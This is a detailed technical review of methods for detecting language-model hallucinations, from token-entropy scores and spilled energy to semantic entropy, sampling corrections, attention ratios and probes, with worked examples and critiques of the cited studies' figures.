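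The reference distribution hardly affects the ranking. When the researchers filled half of it with tokens from false answers, the median AUROC changed by 0.0002. Pooling all the answers without labels worked as well as using labels. They attribute this to the large overlap between the two distributions. A simpler reason is that F₀ never falls as entropy rises. If the score used only the mean, any steadily rising curve would put the answers in the same order, whatever data it came from. With two terms, the curve can only shift the balance between them. A tester would still need a good reference distribution to set the threshold, but the AUROC doesn't measure that.

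### A significant difference and a weak classifier

The paper's central claim is that the distribution of token entropies is a "fingerprint" of hallucination. When the researchers pooled the tokens from correct answers and those from false ones, the two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations. But the differences were small, with a median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.100. At that distance, the best threshold on a single token's entropy would flag 10 percentage points more of the tokens in false answers than of those in correct ones, for example 30% against 20%.

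Such a difference is easy to detect in a large sample. With 500 answers of ten tokens each, and 27% of them false (the study's median error rate), a distance of about 0.04 would be significant at the 5% level. This assumes that the 5,000 tokens are independent. A significant result shows that true and false answers differ on average, but it doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is false.

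Cohen's d, another measure of the difference, makes it possible to estimate how well a single answer can be classified. It is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and its median in the study was 0.192. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.192, the AUROC is about 0.55, so one token's entropy is barely better than guessing.

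Averaging over several tokens separates the groups better. With 20 independent tokens, the gap between the groups' averages stays the same, but the standard deviation of the average is smaller by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. This raises d to 0.86 and the AUROC to about 0.73.

Tokens in the same answer are not independent, however. An awkward question or a loose style can raise the entropy of all of them, and averaging does not remove this shared variation. If every pair of tokens in an answer had a correlation of 0.1, 20 tokens would carry as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 7, independent ones, and the AUROC would be about 0.64. An answer of any length would carry no more information than ten independent tokens, which limits the AUROC to about 0.67.

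Villani and colleagues checked for dependence between neighbouring tokens and found a median correlation of 0.061, which they consider mild. Their check is not very sensitive. It measures fluctuations within each answer, so it misses anything that raises the entropy of the whole answer. It also counts correlations within a certain band as noise, and for a four-token answer that band runs from −0.98 to 0.98. Still, the overall result roughly matches the formula for independent tokens, which gives an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.70 for the study's typical answers of 4 to 15 tokens. The measured median was 0.653.

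The researchers also prove that, if tokens are independent, their test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer. In a simulation, both error rates fell below 1 in 1,000 for 1,000-token answers. But the simulation drew every token of a "false answer" from the pool of tokens in false answers. A real 1,000-token essay may contain one wrong date, and the other 995 or so tokens would look like those of a correct essay. We do not expect error rates this low on real long answers, and the study did not test the method on any.

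After the researchers subtracted each group's average, the distributions still differed significantly in all 80 combinations, which they take as evidence that the shape carries information of its own. But entropy can't fall below zero, and many tokens have values close to it. When the average rises, the upper tail usually grows while most values stay near zero. Subtracting each group's average then shifts these near-zero values by different amounts, which creates a new gap between the groups. The shapes do differ, but this doesn't show that shape adds much to a detector that already uses the average, and the AUROCs suggest that it doesn't.

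### Other limits of the study

Villani and colleagues built each reference distribution from the same answers they used to measure the AUROC. Since the reference hardly matters, this probably inflated the figures very little. They also designed the formula around patterns in these data and then confirmed it by comparing 44 variants on the same 80 combinations, which is a bigger concern. The formula's median advantage of 0.001 over average entropy could easily disappear on new data.

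The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and inexpensive model, judged the answers of the open-weight models, while the much stronger GPT-5.4 judged those of the OpenAI models. This makes the difference in results between the two groups hard to interpret. On NQ-Open, the median AUROC was 0.684 for the OpenAI models and 0.564 for the open-weight ones, and there was a similar gap in biomedicine. More capable models may have more informative entropies, or the better judge may have made fewer mistakes. Sampling temperature could also have contributed, since it was 0 for the open-weight models and 0.7 for the OpenAI models.

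If the entropies of true and false answers have the same distribution, no test that uses only those entropies can separate them. This can happen, for example, when a model has learned incorrect facts in training.

### Training a detector on the full distribution

The Calibrated Entropy Score reduces each step to one number and ignores the order of the tokens. LOS-Net, a detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, instead uses the 1,000 highest probabilities at each step, along with the probability and rank of the token the model chose. A small neural network with about a million parameters then learns from labelled answers which patterns go with errors.

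They tested it on questions that require combining two facts (HotpotQA), film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative (IMDB) and questions about film roles (Movies). The labels again recorded whether answers were correct. For Mistral 7B, the AUROCs were:

| Test set | Best simple score | Network that sees only the chosen tokens | LOS-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
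| IMDB | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A simple score here is the mean, minimum or maximum of the chosen tokens' probabilities, or of the raw scores behind them. Using the full distribution adds 0.03 to 0.04 in each row. On IMDB, training produced by far the largest gain, even without the full distribution. The verdict on a review depends on one or two words, and a trained network can probably learn where in the answer they appear, which a plain average cannot do.

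LOS-Net's training doesn't carry over well. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied it to a new model or a new set of questions without retraining, it did not beat the simple scores. After further training on labelled answers from the new setting, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases for new models and 15 of 18 for new question sets. A pattern of probabilities that indicates an error in one setting may therefore mean little in another, and a tester without labelled answers gains nothing from using LOS-Net instead of the simple scores.

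Other trained detectors use less data. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) estimates the entropy per generated token from at most ten probabilities at each step. It then learns separate weights for the most likely token, the second most likely and so on, using both their average and their maximum contributions. The learned version did better than the plain entropy rate on several question sets. In *Shed-Hd* (2025), Vathul, Lee and colleagues trained a network of about 650,000 parameters on the sequence of entropies, so that it could use their order. They report that it generalized better to unfamiliar question sets than detectors that use the model's internal states, but all the answers they used came from a single model with one billion parameters.

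### Looking only at the tokens that matter

If most tokens carry no fact, a detector could ignore them. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token with content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They compute the entropy H over the 100 most likely tokens at that position and convert it into a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If the probability is split equally between two names, the score is about 0.85.

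Gabriel and Wang asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 trivia questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, without supplying any documents. Their score based on word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for sampling ten more answers and grouping them by meaning, and 0.700 for asking the model to state its confidence. The advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so they claim only that their score matches sampling. They also tested whether the score simply reflected answer length. Once they controlled for correctness, the correlation with length almost vanished on PopQA, but a correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

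These figures look much better than those of Villani and colleagues, but the tasks differ. On PopQA, the models got only 19% to 27% of the questions right, so much of the detector's task was separating a minority of known facts from a majority of guesses. The average AUROC was 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, where the models were right more than half the time. Short answers also suit the method, because their first word is usually the start of a name. In a full sentence such as "The engineer was born in Dijon", the first content word is "engineer", which gives no information about the city. Gabriel and Wang say they do not expect the score to catch falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability.

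### Spilled energy

A more unusual proposal comes from Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*. Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw score for each token, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over all tokens. Minut and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics, where states with low energy are more probable. In their interpretation, two quantities both describe the energy of the text so far: the logit of the token that the model has just chosen, and the logarithm of the sum at the next step. Spilled energy is the difference between them:

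spilled energy = logit of the chosen token − ln(sum at the next step)

The researchers argue that spilled energy should be zero and that departures from zero go with errors. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because adding 10 to every logit raises the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials by 10 without changing any probability. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so do logits of 15, 13 and 11. A model can therefore have perfectly consistent probabilities and a large spilled energy. Whether spilled energy detects errors has to be tested by experiment.

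In one experiment, researchers took sums of 13-digit numbers and changed the results at random, sometimes by only 1 to 10. Spilled energy separated the correct results from the altered ones well. But the researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the experiment shows how a model reacts to a number it would not have written, and the errors a model produces on its own are harder to detect.

On nine benchmarks that used the models' own errors, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 0.775 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, compared with 0.634 for the plain logit. Scores varied widely by benchmark. Spilled energy reached 0.975 on HotpotQA questions with the relevant text supplied, but only 0.490 on Winogrande, where the question names two people or things and the model has to work out which one a sentence refers to. On film reviews, it scored 0.477 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

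The method also depends on knowing which tokens contain the answer. Minut and colleagues find them by prompting the model for a brief answer, which adds a step to an otherwise single-pass method. They report that this improves detection with spilled energy by about 24%. Without it, the average AUROC would be about 0.49 if they mean percentage points, or 0.59 if they mean a relative gain. The detector would also raise false alarms at punctuation and at the starts of sentences, where many continuations are possible.

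Their tables also show that a fixed rule for reading such scores can fail on another version of the same model. A related measure uses only the sum at a single step. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its AUROC was 0.899 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.109 for the version without chat training. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector would work almost as well with its scores reversed, so high values went with errors in one version and with correct answers in the other.

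### What later training does to the probabilities

Post-training, the second stage of training, teaches a chat model to follow instructions. It also changes the model's probabilities, which may make them less useful as a measure of doubt. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

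Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If post-training raised one answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's from 0.8 to 0.98, both new probabilities would overstate the model's accuracy, but the second answer would still rank above the first.

Minut and colleagues compared models with and without instruction training and found mixed effects on ranking. With the training, the average AUROC of the plain logit fell slightly for Llama 3, from 0.569 to 0.546, but rose for Mistral, from 0.495 to 0.634. The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math* reports that instruction training hurt detection based on confidence, which is true only of Llama. Spilled energy improved by about 0.04 for both. Two small models are too few to establish a general rule. The ten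 models Villani and colleagues studied had all had instruction training, so this training evidently doesn't erase the signal.

It is less clear how this applies to the leading models of late 2026, many of which reason at length before they answer. Once a model has chosen a date in its reasoning, it may give that date a probability near 1 in the final answer, even if the date was a guess. A detector would then have to examine the reasoning too, which the provider may not disclose.

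### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but commercial providers disclose less. Villani and colleagues obtained the 20 most likely tokens at each step for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini through Microsoft's Azure service. These studies do not report what providers disclose for newer models, so a tester has to check the documentation for the exact model.

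Twenty probabilities are usually enough to estimate entropy. In one test by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the ten most likely tokens held more than 99% of the probability on average, and limiting LOS-Net to those ten lowered its AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.718. Spilled energy can't be calculated from probabilities alone, because it needs the raw logits, and a list of probabilities doesn't include the sum that the model divided by to produce them.

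## Do fabricated answers change when the question is asked again?

A detector based on word probabilities can't easily distinguish doubt about a fact from a free choice of wording. Sampling methods avoid this problem by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers. If a model has learned a museum's opening time, its wording may vary but the time should stay the same. If it is guessing, the time should vary too, as the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 did. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable answer.

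How much a guess varies depends on the question. If a model picked birthdays uniformly at random from 365 dates, ten answers would all be different about 88% of the time. Opening times are more predictable. A model with no information about this museum, but which has learned that museums tend to open at 9:00, might give that time with 80% probability. Most of its answers would agree, and about 11% of the time all ten would, even though they were all fabricated.

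### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method has three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. It also answers once at 0.1, and the researchers grade this answer as right or wrong.
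2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. A second language model judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
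3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** The formula is the one for token entropy, with groups in place of tokens:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version sums the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to add up to 1. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it needs only the text of the answers.

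If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the discrete version gives about 1.09 nats. Ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Each question gets a single entropy score, not one for each answer. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A high score flags the correct answer as well as the wrong one.

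### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. These models date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

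The choice of task also favoured the method. Some of the questions came from reading tests, but the researchers left out the passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. A model asked about a text it can't see will often guess, and semantic entropy detects guesses.

The researchers limit their claim to unstable errors, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude errors learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods rewarded in training. Their labels recorded only whether an answer was right, so the AUROC also counts the excluded errors against the method. They therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects unstable errors alone.

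### SelfCheckGPT and kernel language entropy

SelfCheckGPT (Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, 2023) scores a particular answer by comparing it with further samples. It looks for shared word sequences, tests for entailment or asks a language model whether they agree. A user might have one answer, for which a tester draws the ten samples from the example above. Four samples disagree with the user's answer if it matches the group of six, and nine disagree if it matches one of the two answers that appear only once. The semantic entropy of the samples is 1.09 in both cases. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler module that pools the words of all the samples and treats an answer as suspicious if its words are rare in the pool.

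Kernel language entropy, introduced by Alexander Nikitin and colleagues in 2024, replaces yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. The program builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers and scales it so that the diagonal adds up to 1. It then computes the table's eigenvalues, which also add up to 1 and play the part of the group probabilities:

kernel entropy = −Σ λ ln λ

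For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers (s = 1) give an entropy of 0, and unrelated ones (s = 0) give 0.69. Discrete semantic entropy can only be one of these two values, while kernel language entropy can also take values in between, such as 0.33 when s = 0.8.

### Mistakes in the grouping

Semantic entropy depends on how a program groups answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where the grouping went wrong. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and just "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged an answer that was consistent for most purposes.

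For short answers about people's lives, the researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but it can make the result depend on the order of the answers. For example, the answers might be "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If the year comes first and the program compares later answers only with it, all three join one group and the entropy is 0, although the two full dates contradict each other. If the year comes last, there are two groups.

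A grounded answer looks doubtful if the tester counts differently worded versions of it as different answers, and a guess goes unnoticed if the tester groups conflicting answers together. The tester can't fix both errors by moving one threshold. The right level of detail also depends on the question, since the difference between a year and a full date matters for a birthday but often not for a product launch.

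### Answers that ten samples miss

Even with perfect grouping, a small sample misses some of the meanings a model would produce, so its entropy is too low on average. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree. The measured entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.33.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of everything unseen as n₁/N, where N is the number of samples and n₁ is the number of groups with only one member. With groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this is 2/10, or 0.2. If K is the number of groups observed, the corrected number is

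K / (1 − n₁/N) = KN / (N − n₁) = (4 × 10) / (10 − 2) = 5

The estimate is one missing group. This equates the missing share of the probability with the missing share of the groups, which is accurate only if all groups are about equally likely. Unseen answers are usually rarer than seen ones, so more than one group may be missing.

A related formula corrects the entropy itself. It multiplies each group's share by 0.8, the estimated total probability of the groups already seen, and gives extra weight to rare groups because a sample could easily have missed them. In the example, this raises the entropy from 1.09 to about 1.42.

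The Good–Turing correction is undefined when all ten answers differ, because N − n₁ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate based on the strength of entailment between every pair of answers. When all ten answers agree, even if they are wrong, there are no single-member groups, so the corrected number of groups stays at one and the entropy at zero.

McCabe and colleagues tested the combined method on four question sets, using five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the semantic entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, the combined method came closer to this value than the plain calculation did for all 20 pairings of model and question set. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73.

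A more accurate entropy doesn't necessarily catch more false answers, however. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, proposed a further estimator called SHADE. It combines a refined Good–Turing estimate with a "soft" count of groups, to which clusters of similar answers contribute without a strict boundary between them. When the samples seem to cover most of the probability, SHADE takes a weighted average of the two estimates. Otherwise it uses something close to the larger one. With five samples, it reduced the average error in the number of groups from 4.18 to 2.86, again measured against 100 samples. The gains in detecting wrong answers were much smaller:

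| Samples | Plain entropy (AUROC) | Number of groups (AUROC) | SHADE (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.694 |

These are averages over four question sets. SHADE was best with five samples but worst with ten, even though its count of groups was still the most accurate. Counting the groups did about as well as computing their entropy.

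Pan and colleagues also list discrete semantic entropy separately from plain entropy, although they describe both as applying the same formula to the groups. The two rows differ by 0.03 to 0.09, probably because the implementations differ. That difference is larger than SHADE's gain at any sample size, so a tester may benefit more from grouping answers correctly than from correcting for unseen answers.

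### Temperature

Scores from sampling methods depend on the temperature the tester chooses. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, their entropy is 0.80. It falls to 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.02 at 2, although the model itself is unchanged. A threshold that suits one temperature will flag too many or too few answers at another.

No single temperature works best for all questions. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature for detectors that combine sampling with word probabilities. On HotpotQA's two-fact questions, the average AUROC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range. Extra randomness can reveal that an answer was a guess, but it can also add variation unrelated to error.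 Some services don't offer a temperature setting. Villani and colleagues, whose study of token entropy also covered sampling methods, report that GPT-5.4 had none.

### How sampling methods did in a later comparison

Villani and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and tested several sampling methods on the same answers as their Calibrated Entropy Score. Their AUROCs for GPT-4o mini were:

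| Question set | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Average token entropy (one answer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.690 |
| CoQA | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| DROP | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.660 | 0.552 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K | 0.536 | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.682 |
| NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.584 | 0.696 |
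| SQuAD | 0.602 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.748 |
| SVAMP | 0.560 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.590 | 0.694 |
| TriviaQA | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.554 | 0.622 |

Kernel language entropy beat standard semantic entropy on all eight sets, which suggests that putting each answer in exactly one group loses useful information. Discrete semantic entropy also beat the standard version on all eight, so weighting the groups by the model's probabilities made detection worse here. But the average token entropy of a single answer beat kernel language entropy on seven of the eight sets. The lead was largest on GSM8K, at 0.106. On CoQA and SVAMP the lead was below 0.01, much less than the standard deviations there of about 0.05 to 0.06.

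Sampling did better on some other models. For Llama 3 8B, kernel language entropy beat average token entropy on six of the eight question sets. Across all 80 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was about 0.65 for both approaches.

These scores are far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Newer models are not the main reason, because the gap also appears with two models that both studies tested, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 Chat. Both studies used questions from BioASQ, NQ-Open, SQuAD, SVAMP and TriviaQA. In the original study, semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. In the later one, it averaged about 0.63 on these five datasets for each of the two models.

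The set-ups differed in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues asked models for a full sentence, grouped the answers with GPT-3.5 and graded them with GPT-4. Villani and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, grouped the answers with a smaller entailment model and graded these models' answers with GPT-4.1 nano. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, but together they changed the AUROC by more than the improvement reported for most new methods.

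### Combining meanings with word probabilities

Two answers can agree in meaning while the model's word probabilities still indicate uncertainty. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tried to use both signals. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini) on up to seven tasks, with 30 to 200 questions each. In most tasks, the labels recorded whether an answer was correct, but for summaries of invented financial texts, they recorded whether the source text supported the summary.

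The simplest of their new scores, TopK, needs no training. It takes the average token entropy over all ten answers and adds the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities. A model that is confident in one sample and hesitant in the next therefore gets a higher score, even if the samples agree. Stacked is a trained classifier that combines many such token measures with a measure of how much the meanings differ. On difficult finance and law questions from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the AUROCs were:

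| Model | Semantic entropy | TopK | Stacked (one version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.522 | 0.621 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.515 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.523 | 0.767 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.503 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

Semantic entropy was close to guessing for all four models. Some version of Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task, while methods based only on meaning did so in one. But Stacked needs labelled answers from the task it is used on, and the researchers did not test whether it works on new tasks without them.

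The main weakness of semantic entropy was that so many wrong answers scored zero. Depending on the task, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with a hallucinated answer. This limits the AUROC directly. A false answer with a score of zero can at best tie with a true one, and a tie counts as half. If z is the share of false answers that score zero, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − z/2

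On the financial summaries, where z was 99%, the limit is about 0.505. The measured value for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.504.

Word probabilities helped with some of these cases. Among questions whose samples formed a single group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for good ones on six of the seven tasks. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the task, scored below the median for good ones.

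These results don't show that up to 99% of the errors were consistent errors, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by similarity rather than entailment. They used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and put two texts in the same group if their embeddings were similar enough. Ten summaries of one article are bound to be similar, even if each contains a different wrong figure. Short answers have the same problem. The correct answer to one finance question was "December 15, 2022", and the model answered December 15, 2021. The embeddings of these dates may be so close that the program treats them as one answer.

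The results for handwritten cheques support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.4 read the amounts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500. A score related to kernel language entropy used the same similarities without a cut-off and reached 0.774. The samples did differ in a useful way that the grouping had hidden.

The new scores were not very stable either. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer the questions again, TopK's AUROC on the finance and law questions fell from 0.735 to 0.621. On the financial summaries it fell from 0.610 to 0.309, so good summaries now tended to get the higher scores. Chance and the automatic grading could both have contributed, since each run had fewer than 200 summaries, but a tester would still have to check even the direction of the score before using it.

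### What repeated sampling costs

Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers in addition to the one the user wants, then comparing them. If all ten differ, checking entailment in both directions for all 45 pairs takes up to 90 calls to the second model. If all ten agree, the program only compares the other nine with the first, which takes 18 calls. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If the model reasons at length before answering, each sample may include a new chain of reasoning.

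Longer texts take much more computation to check. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Resampling whole sentences didn't work, because a new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their job. So they had a language model write six questions for each claim, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers.

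That makes 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims, not counting the entailment checks. The method did better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. But some of the signal may have come from hedging. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the entropy to its maximum, regardless of how well the answers agreed.

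Drawing more samples does not always improve results. Pawar and colleagues varied the number from 3 to 20 and found that ten gave the best average on the text tasks, but the best number differed from task to task. In the comparison by Villani and colleagues, token entropy from a single answer did about as well as sampling, so sampling makes most sense when a provider does not disclose token probabilities.

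## Do the model's internal states show that it is fabricating?

Repeated sampling cannot flag a guess that the model gives every time. A tester who can run the model can also examine the calculations behind the answer, which may differ depending on whether the model is recalling a learned fact or filling a gap with something plausible.

### Hidden states, attention and probes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

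Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head divides a total weight of 1 for each token among that token and the earlier ones. When a model is about to write a museum's opening time, one head might put 0.7 of its weight on "10:00" in the leaflet and spread the other 0.3 over the rest of the text.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from labelled answers. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

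p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If the hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.1, then the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. The meaning of p depends on the labels: it estimates the chance of an error if they recorded whether answers were correct, or the chance of missing support if they recorded whether a document supported the answers.

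### Distance from the source

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, developed a distributional test for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their hypothesis is that the representations of an answer's tokens resemble those of the prompt when the answer follows the documents, and move away from them when it doesn't. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

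MMD² = average similarity within the prompt + average similarity within the answer − 2 × average similarity between prompt and answer

The similarity of two tokens is exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance between their lists of numbers and σ is the median distance in that text. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 among prompt tokens and 0.50 among answer tokens. If the average between prompt tokens and answer tokens is 0.42, MMD² is 0.06. If that average is only 0.30, MMD² rises to 0.30, and the answer is more suspect.

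The raw distance is hard to compare between texts of different lengths, so the researchers convert it into a p-value. The program recalculates the distance 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens to estimate how large a distance could arise by chance if prompt and answer had the same distribution. Neighbouring tokens get related weights because their representations tend to be alike. If 204 of the random distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 205/2,049, or 0.10, and the suspicion score is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The conversion improved AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test set, by up to 0.09.

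The test uses the outputs of individual attention heads, because the signal was usually weaker in whole layers. From labelled examples, the researchers choose up to six heads that best separate good answers from bad ones, and they average the scores. The AUROCs were:

| Test set | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
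| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MS MARCO (questions with retrieved text) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The MS MARCO and news sets have human labels and longer texts, and Oblovatny and colleagues consider them closer to real use. On these sets, the distance did little better than maximum entropy, a much simpler score that needs only the model's word probabilities. Maximum entropy reached 0.62 to 0.68 on MS MARCO and 0.53 to 0.60 on the news summaries.

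The results also depend heavily on which heads are chosen. To avoid needing labelled hallucinations, the researchers tried choosing heads with datasets of human judgements about entailment. On SQuAD, heads chosen with one such dataset, SNLI, gave LLaMA 2 13B an AUROC of 0.94, but heads chosen with a similar dataset, MNLI, gave 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A tester without labelled answers could not tell which set of heads to trust.

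Across layers, the distance correlates strongly with the output of a separate program that tests for entailment, which suggests that it reflects information in the answer that is missing from the prompt. But that information may be true, as when a model correctly overrides the outdated leaflet. At best, closeness shows that an answer is faithful to a source that may itself be wrong. It may not even show that, since a summary can use the article's own words and still mix up who did what. If the prompt contains only a question, there is no source to compare the answer with.

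### Attention to the source

Another way to test whether an answer depends on a source is to measure how much the model attends to it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this with the lookback ratio. For each head and each new token, it compares the average attention weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a token of the answer so far:

lookback ratio = A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(answer))

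Suppose a prompt of 200 tokens gets 80% of the attention and the ten tokens of the answer so far get 20%. The averages per token are 0.004 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.02), or about 0.17, even though most of the attention is on the prompt. The normal ratio varies between attention heads, so a classifier has to learn which ratios go with unsupported statements. Chuang and colleagues needed about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples to train theirs. The classifier they trained on a 7-billion-parameter model also worked on a 13-billion-parameter one. Using the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations at each stage of writing reduced hallucinations in XSum summaries by 9.6%. Researchers still use the measure, and *LEMON* (2026), a study of attention-based monitors for new models, describes it in detail.

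Attention shows where a head takes information from, but not what the later layers do with it. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 5,000 questions about films to LLaMA 2 7B, each with a list of facts that contained the answer. They measured how strongly attention concentrated on the facts that link the question directly to the answer, and how closely the hidden states of the answer matched the supplied facts. Both measures differed significantly between right and wrong answers, with p-values below 0.001 for attention and 10⁻²⁶ for the match. But the correlations with correctness were only about 0.05 and 0.15 in size, so attention accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in correctness and the match for about 2.3%.

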